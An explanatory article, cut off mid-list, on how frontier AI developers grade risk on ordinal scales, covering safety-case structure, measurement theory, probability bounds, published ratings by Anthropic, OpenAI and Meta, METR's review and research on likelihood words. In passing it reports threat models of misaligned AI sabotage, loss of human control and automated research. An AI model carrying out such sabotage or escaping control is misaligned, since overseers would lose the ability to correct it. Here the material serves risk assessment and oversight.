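# Ordinal risk scales in frontier AI safety cases

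## Safety cases, risk grades and kinds of scale

An ordinal risk scale is a set of ordered grades, such as "very low", "low", "moderate" and "high", with no defined distances between them. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, use these grades to state how much danger a model poses. A grade for a whole model usually rests on many smaller judgements about the different ways people could be harmed, the safeguards against those harms and the quality of the evidence. These judgements have to be combined into one, but ordinary arithmetic does not work on grades that have only an order. Safety engineering, measurement theory and a branch of mathematics called possibility theory are all relevant to what might work instead.

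### Claims, arguments and evidence

Such judgements usually appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many writers take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The version that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

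Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas took them up after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The idea in each industry was that the regulator sets a goal and the operator, who knows the system best, has to show how it meets that goal. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it looked sensible and that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod also highlighted the danger that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

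*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) lists four components of an AI safety case: an objective, which defines what "safe enough" means in that case; an argument that the system meets the objective; evidence for the argument; and the scope within which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough, because the argument has to be about outcomes.

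*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example that uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, for instance about what a model can do. Evidence supports a claim directly and can be a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument explains why smaller claims or a piece of evidence are enough to establish a larger claim.

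Their main claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They split it into two subclaims:

- The system would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The split depends on a side-claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. This is true by definition, since "novel" here means "not conventional". Other splits in the template depend on side-claims that could easily be false, for example that the developer has identified the right attack scenarios to worry about.

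Goemans and colleagues break the first subclaim down into particular scenarios. In one, the model helps a "technical non-expert", a class of attacker ranked below a cybersecurity apprentice, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice could. They then replace the scenario with a measurable proxy, performance on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A test result can support the lowest-level claim, that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice would. The second subclaim is harder to support because nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For this subclaim, the template relies on evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency.

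Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this second subclaim comes with evidence but no argument. The objection seems right. Good monitoring is a reason to think that the developer would notice a novel attack, but it doesn't show that there is no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm could occur before the response.

The template dates from 2024, when developers relied mostly on showing that a model lacked dangerous abilities, and it serves here only to illustrate the structure. Its claims are binary, so a claim counts as simply true once the evidence is in. Goemans and colleagues list this as something to improve, because in practice developers will believe some claims more firmly than others. The evidence is uneven too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety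 cases into types that include behavioural testing, comparison against benchmarks, explanations of a model's inner workings, and structured expert judgement where test data are incomplete. Experts can often say which of two dangers is greater long before they can put a number on either, and they can use grades to record that ranking.

### Likelihood, severity, risk and confidence

The word "low" can attach to four different quantities in a safety case, and it is good news for only three of them.

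Likelihood is how probable a harm is, ideally over a stated period, and severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Feakins and colleagues use the standard definition of risk from safety engineering, which is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective for a frontier model that sets the limit of acceptable risk at a probability of 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million, of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. This limit combines a likelihood (one in ten million a year) with a severity (at least 1,000 deaths).

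Few people would claim to be able to check a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold in words ("unacceptable") because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. This is probably the best reason for using ordinal grades. A developer who knows only that one danger is less likely than another should not have to invent a probability for each.

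The fourth quantity, confidence, is the degree of belief that a claim is true. It is easy to confuse with likelihood, because the claim may itself be about a likelihood. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one, where the 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather.

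A developer can, to some extent, trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. It can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, with a weak argument. Or it can claim only that the chance of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and support that claim much better. So a "very low" likelihood held with low confidence and a "low" likelihood held with high confidence are different conclusions, and a regulator cannot tell from the grades alone which is more worrying. A grade of "low" is almost useless unless the developer also states what it grades.

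### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How a grade can be used depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist Stevens (1946), a response to a British scientific committee that had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens proposed classifying scales by how far one can change their numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

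Length is on a ratio scale. Multiplying every length by the same positive constant, as in converting feet to inches, preserves their ratios, so a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in inches. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an interval scale. Its zero point is a convention, so a conversion may add a constant as well as multiply by a positive one. Differences in temperature can still be compared, but ratios depend on the unit. For example, 20°C is double 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

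On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Stevens gives the hardness of minerals as the classic example. According to Narens (1981), the numbers can be changed in any strictly monotonic way, meaning that a higher grade always keeps a higher number. Coding "low", "medium" and "high" as 1, 2 and 5 is as correct as coding them as 1, 2 and 3.

Probability has the strictest kind of scale. Certainty is always 1 and impossibility always 0, so there is no unit to choose. A developer that grades likelihood in words without tying them to probabilities is using one of the loosest kinds of scale instead.

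Averaging ordinal grades causes a problem. Suppose one model has two dangers, with likelihoods graded low and high, and another model has two, both graded medium. The grades don't determine which model has the higher average, because they give only the order of the likelihoods and not the distances between them.

| Codes for low, medium, high | Mean of low and high | Mean of medium and medium | Higher mean |
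|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 | low and high |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 | medium and medium |

All three codings preserve the order of the grades, but they give three different answers. The judgements about the two models are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the choice of numbers, which was arbitrary. Comparing the models by their highest or lowest grade gives the same result under every coding: the first model has the higher maximum and the lower minimum. Maximum and minimum are essentially the only rules with this property for combining two grades, which is why possibility theory is based on them.

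Having more scores does not solve the problem. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* recounts an example from the mathematician Fred Roberts in which two groups have scores from 1 to 5. Roberts recodes the five levels as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keeps their order, and the group that had been behind now leads by 101 to 100. Comparing the two medians (the middle scores) would give the same result under either coding.

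Researchers have long disputed how seriously to take this. Stevens held that "in the strictest propriety" researchers ought not to take means on ordinal scales, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice, since it often led to fruitful results. Some later statisticians rejected the restrictions altogether. *Measured Inference* describes a middle position, due to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, that people may calculate whatever they like from ordinal data, but only "meaningful" hypotheses, roughly those whose truth does not depend on the coding, are of scientific interest.

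The middle position seems right for safety cases. Psychologists who average ordinal scores can often check whether the averages predict anything, and the useful results come from those checks. A developer who averages grades for catastrophic harm has hardly any outcomes to check against, so if the conclusion changes with the numbers assigned to the grades, there is little other evidence to support it.

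### Bounds on "or" and "and"

Even if a developer knew the numerical probability of each part, instead of having only a word for it, those numbers would not determine the probability of the whole, which is also affected by how the parts depend on each other. They would only set a lower and an upper limit on it, given by the Fréchet inequalities. Below, *a* is the probability of A and *b* is the probability of B.

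The probability that at least one of the two happens has these limits:

max(*a*, *b*) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*)

The probability of "A or B" is at least that of the likelier event and at most the sum of the two probabilities. It cannot be lower because "A or B" happens whenever either event does. It cannot be higher because the sum includes every case of A and every case of B, and counts twice the cases where both happen. If a harm could come about in two ways, with probabilities of 2% and 3%, the chance that it comes about in at least one of them is between 3% and 5%. It is 3% if the first never happens without the second, 5% if the two never happen together, and 4.94% if they are independent.

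For both happening together, the limits are:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

If a reviewer gives the first of the two cyber subclaims a 95% chance of being true and the second a 90% chance, the chance that both are true is between 85% and 90%. It can't exceed 90% because that is the chance that the second is true. It is at least 85% because the subclaims have a 5% and a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%.

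When two events each have a small probability, the lower limit on the probability that both happen is zero, and the range is very wide in relative terms. Two safeguards that fail 2% and 3% of the time could fail together as often as 2% of the time, or never. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.06% of the time, about a thirtieth of the upper limit. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates is therefore relying heavily on independence and needs an argument for it.

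The limits for "or" bear on an assumption in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues treat cyber risk as one branch of a larger safety case, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The larger case works only if risks that are each acceptable do not add up to an unacceptable total. They leave that claim for others to support, and suggest that developers would typically turn to third parties, including governments, to assess it. If the risks were given as probabilities, a developer could add them to see how high the total might be. For example, ten dangers at one in a thousand each could come to one in a hundred. Ordinal grades cannot be added, so the developer needs another rule for grading the whole case when, say, every part is graded "very low", and a reason to trust that rule.

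## Risk grades in AI developers' published safety arguments

AI developers publish two kinds of ordered grade that are easy to confuse. A capability level describes what a model can do, while a risk rating describes how much danger remains after the developer accounts for the model's behaviour, its likely users and its safeguards. A very capable model can therefore have a low risk rating if its safeguards work.

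Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes both capability levels and a risk rating. Anthropic puts the model at capability level CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment roughly means a model acting in ways that its developer would find clearly objectionable.

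### Anthropic's ratings for misalignment

Anthropic has rated this risk repeatedly since October 2025.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "low" |
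| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low", up from "very low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

The first rating comes from a pilot report on what the company then called sabotage risk, meaning the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The wording already varied. Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in the report's summary and "very low but not negligible" in its introduction. The post announcing the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), uses "very low, but not fully negligible". The three phrases presumably mean the same thing, but a scale with defined levels would have one name for each level.

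The qualifier "not negligible" is useful because "very low" is the lowest grade Anthropic uses in these ratings, and a reader could easily take it to mean that there is nothing to worry about. Together, the two phrases set a lower and an upper bound on the risk, but neither bound has a number. Anthropic explained that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. It graded its confidence separately, and was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment.

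Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) found that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any earlier Claude model and that people used it more autonomously. The company concluded that the risk had risen but was still "very low". A scale with a few grades can't show a change within one of them, so Anthropic had to add the comparison in words. The comparison is legitimate on an ordinal scale, but it doesn't show how close the risk is to the next grade. Several models in a row could each be riskier than the last and still rate "very low".

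The risk being graded also differs slightly between the reports. The February report covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals, while the April update excluded "honest mistakes". The harm had to be "catastrophic" in February but only "significantly harmful" in April. February's list had eight routes to harm. April's had six, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview for general use and so left out routes that depend on outside users. The lower threshold for harm seems to widen the risk, while the other changes narrow it, so comparing the two grades directly could mislead.

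The June rating is less clear. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", although its most recent rating in the table had been "very low". The most likely explanation is that "low" sometimes means a particular grade and sometimes means that grade or anything below it. In the September card, Anthropic "continue[s]" to assess the risk from automated research as low, although it had rated that risk "very low" in February. Either the grade rose between February and September, or Anthropic was again using "low" in the broader sense.

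In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reported. In the September card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August document, gives the same account. It says that the company's graded claims about the parts of the risk led to "very low", but that the company chose "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz agreed with the choice because he thought the argument itself could easily be wrong.

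A loss of confidence therefore showed up as a higher risk grade, which can be reasonable. Suppose a developer estimates that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if its safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. If the developer is 90% sure that the argument is sound, the overall chance is about 11 in 10,000, and most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

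A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the developer has found more danger or become less sure of its evidence. These call for different responses, because better evidence might bring the grade back down if the developer has become less sure, but not if it has found more danger.

### Four ratings and one judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's activities as a whole and rates four threat models, which are broad accounts of how a catastrophe could happen.

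| Threat model | Overall risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with high-stakes access | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic may have intended the three wordings as three steps on a scale, with automated research at the bottom, but the missing "not negligible" could equally be an oversight. The last rating combines a grade of risk with a grade of confidence. It is unclear whether the uncertainty is the reason for "low" instead of "very low", as it was in August, or is additional to it.

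The third row also shows why capability levels and risk ratings must be kept separate. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge" but rated the risk from known weapons as very low. The risk rating also reflects the protections that the company calls ASL-3, which include automatic filters on conversations and controls against theft of the model. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a third ordered scale, which in this table grades the protections.

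Anthropic defines some parts of its ratings more precisely than others. For sabotage, it gives a relative increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the size of effect it means. It explains likelihood through contrasting cases. Anthropic would consider the harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. These cases help clarify the terms, but the real situation in February lay somewhere between them.

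For each threat model, Anthropic assesses both the risk that its own systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. The first could be very low simply because other companies' models are just as dangerous. The table gives only one rating per threat model, so readers have to check the detailed sections to see which of the two risks it describes.

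Directly after the table, Anthropic states that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models". This reduces three ratings of "very low" and one of "low" to a single "low", as would the max rule, which gives a combination the highest of its parts' grades. Anthropic doesn't present this as a rule, though. "Low for each" describes the four risks separately, and the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens could be as high as the sum of their four probabilities.

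Anthropic then goes further and concludes that, given these low risks, its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do various beneficial things. A cost-benefit test requires some way of comparing harms with benefits, and the ratings don't supply one. Readers can't work out from a "low" rating how much benefit would make up for the risk, particularly when the harm is a global catastrophe, where even a small probability may be too much, so two people could accept all four ratings and disagree about the conclusion without either having made a mistake.

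Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. The report has several pages on the benefits of the company's work, including safety practices that other developers could adopt and information for the public. But the step from four grades to a decision is probably the one that most needs an explicit argument, and the section that covers it, "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination", takes up less than one page of about a hundred.

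### METR's review of a "very low" rating

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review of the part of the February report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. It said it would "likely disagree" with the rating if that evidence were all it had.

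METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as METR received it and an updated one that allows for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. According to the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the risk from automated research of any kind was therefore very low. The claim about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to tell models apart.

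The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who put the chance at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which it thought would be closer to "very low".

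This objection seems decisive against relying on the survey. Respondents answered on an ordinal scale whose bottom grade covered every probability below 50%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the result couldn't have supported a much narrower grade in the conclusion. More respondents wouldn't have helped, because the answers didn't show how far below 50% each person's estimate was.

The rating was for the risk of a catastrophe, but the survey was about a capability. A model could automate research without causing a catastrophe, so the risk could in principle be very low even if the chance of automation were 30%. However, a developer would then need a separate argument that automated research would be safe, and Anthropic wrote that it was focusing on capabilities in this part of the report. METR thought the rating required a very low chance of automation in each relevant field.

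METR had other objections too:

- Anthropic ruled out full automation of research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically, and so create the same risks, while people still chose the overall direction.
- The claim that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research was probably right but needed an explicit argument.
- METR's own trials had made it sceptical that people could judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

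It raised smaller objections to the number of respondents and the framing. The survey's introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and one table included questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

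METR agreed with "very low" because of its own evaluations of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. This evidence came from outside the report, so the two organisations gave the same grade for different reasons, and a comparison of the grades alone would miss their disagreement. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, although METR stated that the company redacted nothing.

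METR graded the rigour of claims on its own ordinal scale and, unlike Anthropic, gave a rule for each grade. It graded a claim's rigour as "sufficient" if it found at most minor issues, "significant issue(s)" if at least one issue introduced meaningful uncertainty, and "critical issue(s)" if at least one was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. Because the worst issue determines the grade, the four significant issues listed in the updated review affect it no more than one would. METR noted that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and might then have classed some issues as critical.

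### Rules that let the worst part decide

OpenAI adopted a similar rule for whole models in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2023). It graded four categories of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical. The highest-rated category set the overall score. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated GPT-4o low in three categories and just barely medium in persuasion, so its overall score was medium.

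Under the max rule, a developer cannot offset one dangerous category with three safe ones. The rule also avoids the problem with averages. But a model rated medium in all four categories would have had the same overall score as GPT-4o, because the score reflects only the worst category and not how many others are nearly as bad.

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue to develop one only if that score was high or lower. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium grades and defined the remaining two, High and Critical, by capability. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Reaching either threshold in a risk category triggers safeguard requirements for that category. "High", which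 in 2023 could describe the risk left after safeguards, in the 2025 version describes what a model could do without them.

The difference between a capability level and a rating of remaining risk became important in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The release is at least consistent with "Critical" as a capability level, since OpenAI's case for release depended on restricting what users could do with the model. It would make no sense if "Critical" were a rating of the remaining risk.

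The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three grades, which it calls risk thresholds: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is high if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios that Meta has linked to a catastrophic outcome, and moderate or lower if it could not substantially contribute to any of them. Meta writes that it sets a model's baseline through "aggregation" of assessments across many scenarios, but gives no formula. Because the definition of high uses the word "any", one such scenario is enough to put a model in that grade, so the rule is in effect the max rule.

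Meta grades a model "critical" if continued development, as opposed to deployment, could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. A model is also critical if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned setting. These conditions depend on when the danger arises, how important the model is to the attack, and how strong the safeguards are, so "critical" is not simply more of what "high" measures. The grade also covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately bound, so this kind of uncertainty can move a model straight to the top of the scale. In August, Anthropic's uncertainty moved its rating up by one step.

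Meta assigns these grades before it applies safeguards and intends them as an upper bound on the risk. They are closer to capability levels than the name "risk threshold" suggests. Meta then assesses the residual risk after safeguards, and may deploy a high or critical model only if the safeguards reduce its risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. In practice, the bottom grade is permission to deploy. But because it has no subdivisions, a model that only just avoids "high" in every scenario gets the same grade as one that poses almost no danger in any.

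The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act, lets developers choose their own scales. Under its safety and security chapter, developers have to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates. They also have to explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The code sets no common tiers or formula for combining them, so two companies can comply while using the same word for different levels of danger.

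## What a grade such as "very low" means, in words and in numbers

Before a developer can combine grades, an assessor has to choose a word for each danger and a reader has to interpret it. If two assessors mean different things by "very low", or a regulator takes the phrase to mean more or less risk than the developer intended, the grades already contain an error that no rule for combining them can remove. Intelligence analysts and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with words for likelihood such as "unlikely".

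### Experiments on words for likelihood

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

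This was an informal poll of a few colleagues. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a larger survey from the same period, with replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They matched 41 expressions to percentages in steps of ten, from 0 to 100. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Only 16 of the expressions passed. "Unlikely" passed, with 80% of analysts close to the most common answer of 20%, but "serious possibility" failed, with only 49% close to its most common answer.

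The survey could not have detected the disagreements that matter most for catastrophic harm, because the lowest answer above zero was 10%, although its result for "unlikely" looks encouraging for risk grades. An analyst who thought "some slight chance" meant one in a hundred and another who thought it meant one in a million would both have had to choose either 0 or 10%, and Wark would have counted them as agreeing.

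Later experiments tested readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed list of likelihood words and publishes a range of probabilities for each. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers in Illinois 13 sentences, most of them from an IPCC report and a few with the likelihood word changed. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. There were four groups:

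- One group saw only the sentences.
- One could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button.
- One saw the IPCC's range in the sentence itself, next to the word.
- One saw a narrower range next to the word, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Readers who saw no numbers in the text gave a median estimate of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Being able to open the table of definitions with a click helped only a little. When a range was printed beside the word, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still above the printed range, which was "less than 10%" or narrower. The share of all estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

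The worst finding for ordinal scales is that many volunteers reversed the order of some terms, giving the supposedly more likely one the lower probability. This happened with 64% of volunteers when the text had no numbers and 50% when it did. Order is the only information an ordinal grade carries, and half of the readers lost some of it even under the best conditions in the experiment. Double negatives in several of the sentences probably increased the reversals. One sentence described it as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a developer's "low" and "very low" are easier to keep in order than terms used in that way.

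*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study of almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples, covering many countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the IPCC's words as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, and adding numbers beside the words brought their readings nearer to the intended meaning. For the most extreme words, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Climate Predictions are Better Understood by Adding Numerical Estimates To Verbal Communications* (2014).

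The volunteers in these studies were members of the public, and a regulator would presumably read a safety case more carefully. But Kent's colleagues did no better, even though they were specialists who had worked on the sentence themselves. If readers of AI risk reports interpret these terms as readers of climate reports do, many will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the developer had in mind. Readers may then hardly notice when a developer changes "very low" to "low" as a warning, even though overestimating the risk might seem to be an error on the safe side.

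### Words, ranges and scenarios

A developer has roughly three options for a grade such as "very low": leave it undefined, define it as a range of probabilities, or define it by describing the circumstances in which it applies.

Readers can check very little about a grade given only in words. They can compare it with the same developer's other grades and ask whether the order makes sense, for instance whether a more capable model with the same safeguards should have a lower grade. But no event would show that "very low" was wrong, because if the harm happens, the developer can reply that events with a very low chance sometimes happen.

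Kent wanted analysts to use words with agreed odds. He and a colleague first listed 11 expressions and attached numbers to them, then decided that the distinctions were far too fine for the evidence they usually had. They started again from the numbers and ended with five grades. The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies now have seven each. The IPCC's are in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). The American ones are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), by ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The lower ends of the three scales look like this:

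| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 20–40% | no separate grade | "almost certainly not", 2–12% |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 0–10% | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |
| US intelligence | 20–45% | 5–20% | "almost no chance", 1–5% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. Both are right, because each follows their own organisation's table. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that many organisations have such lists, that the lists vary greatly, and that researchers have tested only a few of them. Without a table, two AI developers who both wrote "very low" could easily differ more in what they meant than the analyst and the IPCC author do.

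The two modern scales also differ in structure. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", and a grade such as "unlikely" sets only an upper limit. The American bands do not overlap, so a grade sets a lower limit as well. Anthropic appears to have used "low" in both senses in its 2026 reports, which would be harmless if the company stated the intended sense each time. Budescu recommends that the IPCC remove the overlaps and move its boundaries closer to ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American respondents' everyday use of the words and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of readings fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own.

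Readers can check a numerical range against outcomes over time. If an agency grades 50 events as "very unlikely" on the American scale, between about 3 and 10 of them should happen. If 20 happen, the agency's grades are too low. This check needs many similar judgements with known outcomes, which is realistic for intelligence but not for catastrophes. Ten models would probably cause no disaster whether each had a 1% or a 0.001% chance of causing one.

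The tables would also need several more grades at the bottom to be suitable for catastrophic harm. The IPCC's lowest grade covers everything from 1% down to zero, so it includes both the limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues sketch and a risk 100,000 times greater. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal for an AI risk scale with likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude.

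Adopting a table doesn't guarantee that people use it, either. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the American scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and doubts that analysts consult it much.

Both organisations separate likelihood from confidence. The IPCC has five grades of confidence, from "very low" (the worst) to "very high", and tells authors that readers should not interpret them as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" mixes the two in the way that ODNI's rule is meant to prevent.

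Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" might then mean one probability for a rain shower and another for a pandemic. This would be a problem for a scale that grades likelihood and severity separately and combines them later, because the likelihood grade would already include part of the severity.

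The remaining option is to define the word by a scenario, as Anthropic does with its contrasting cases for sabotage. An outsider with access to the company could check what its models can reliably do and how closely people review the models' work. But the scenario doesn't include the probability of harm when those conditions hold, so a reader can confirm that the developer applied its own definition correctly and still not know whether the risk is acceptable.

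Civil aviation has a description and a number that support each other, but no AI developer has a comparable pair for "very low". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, quote a safety requirement that a failure is "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". Murray and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is less than one per billion flight hours. If an aircraft type has 1,000 planes and each flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total and, at one failure per billion hours, has about a 6% chance of ever suffering the failure. The description therefore roughly matches the number, so an engineer who doubts one can check it against the other.

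### The case for numbers

Murray and colleagues want developers to go further and estimate the risk itself. They work mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, and published their method in December 2025. It has six steps:

1. Divide an area of risk, such as cyberattacks, into scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack, and choose a representative set.
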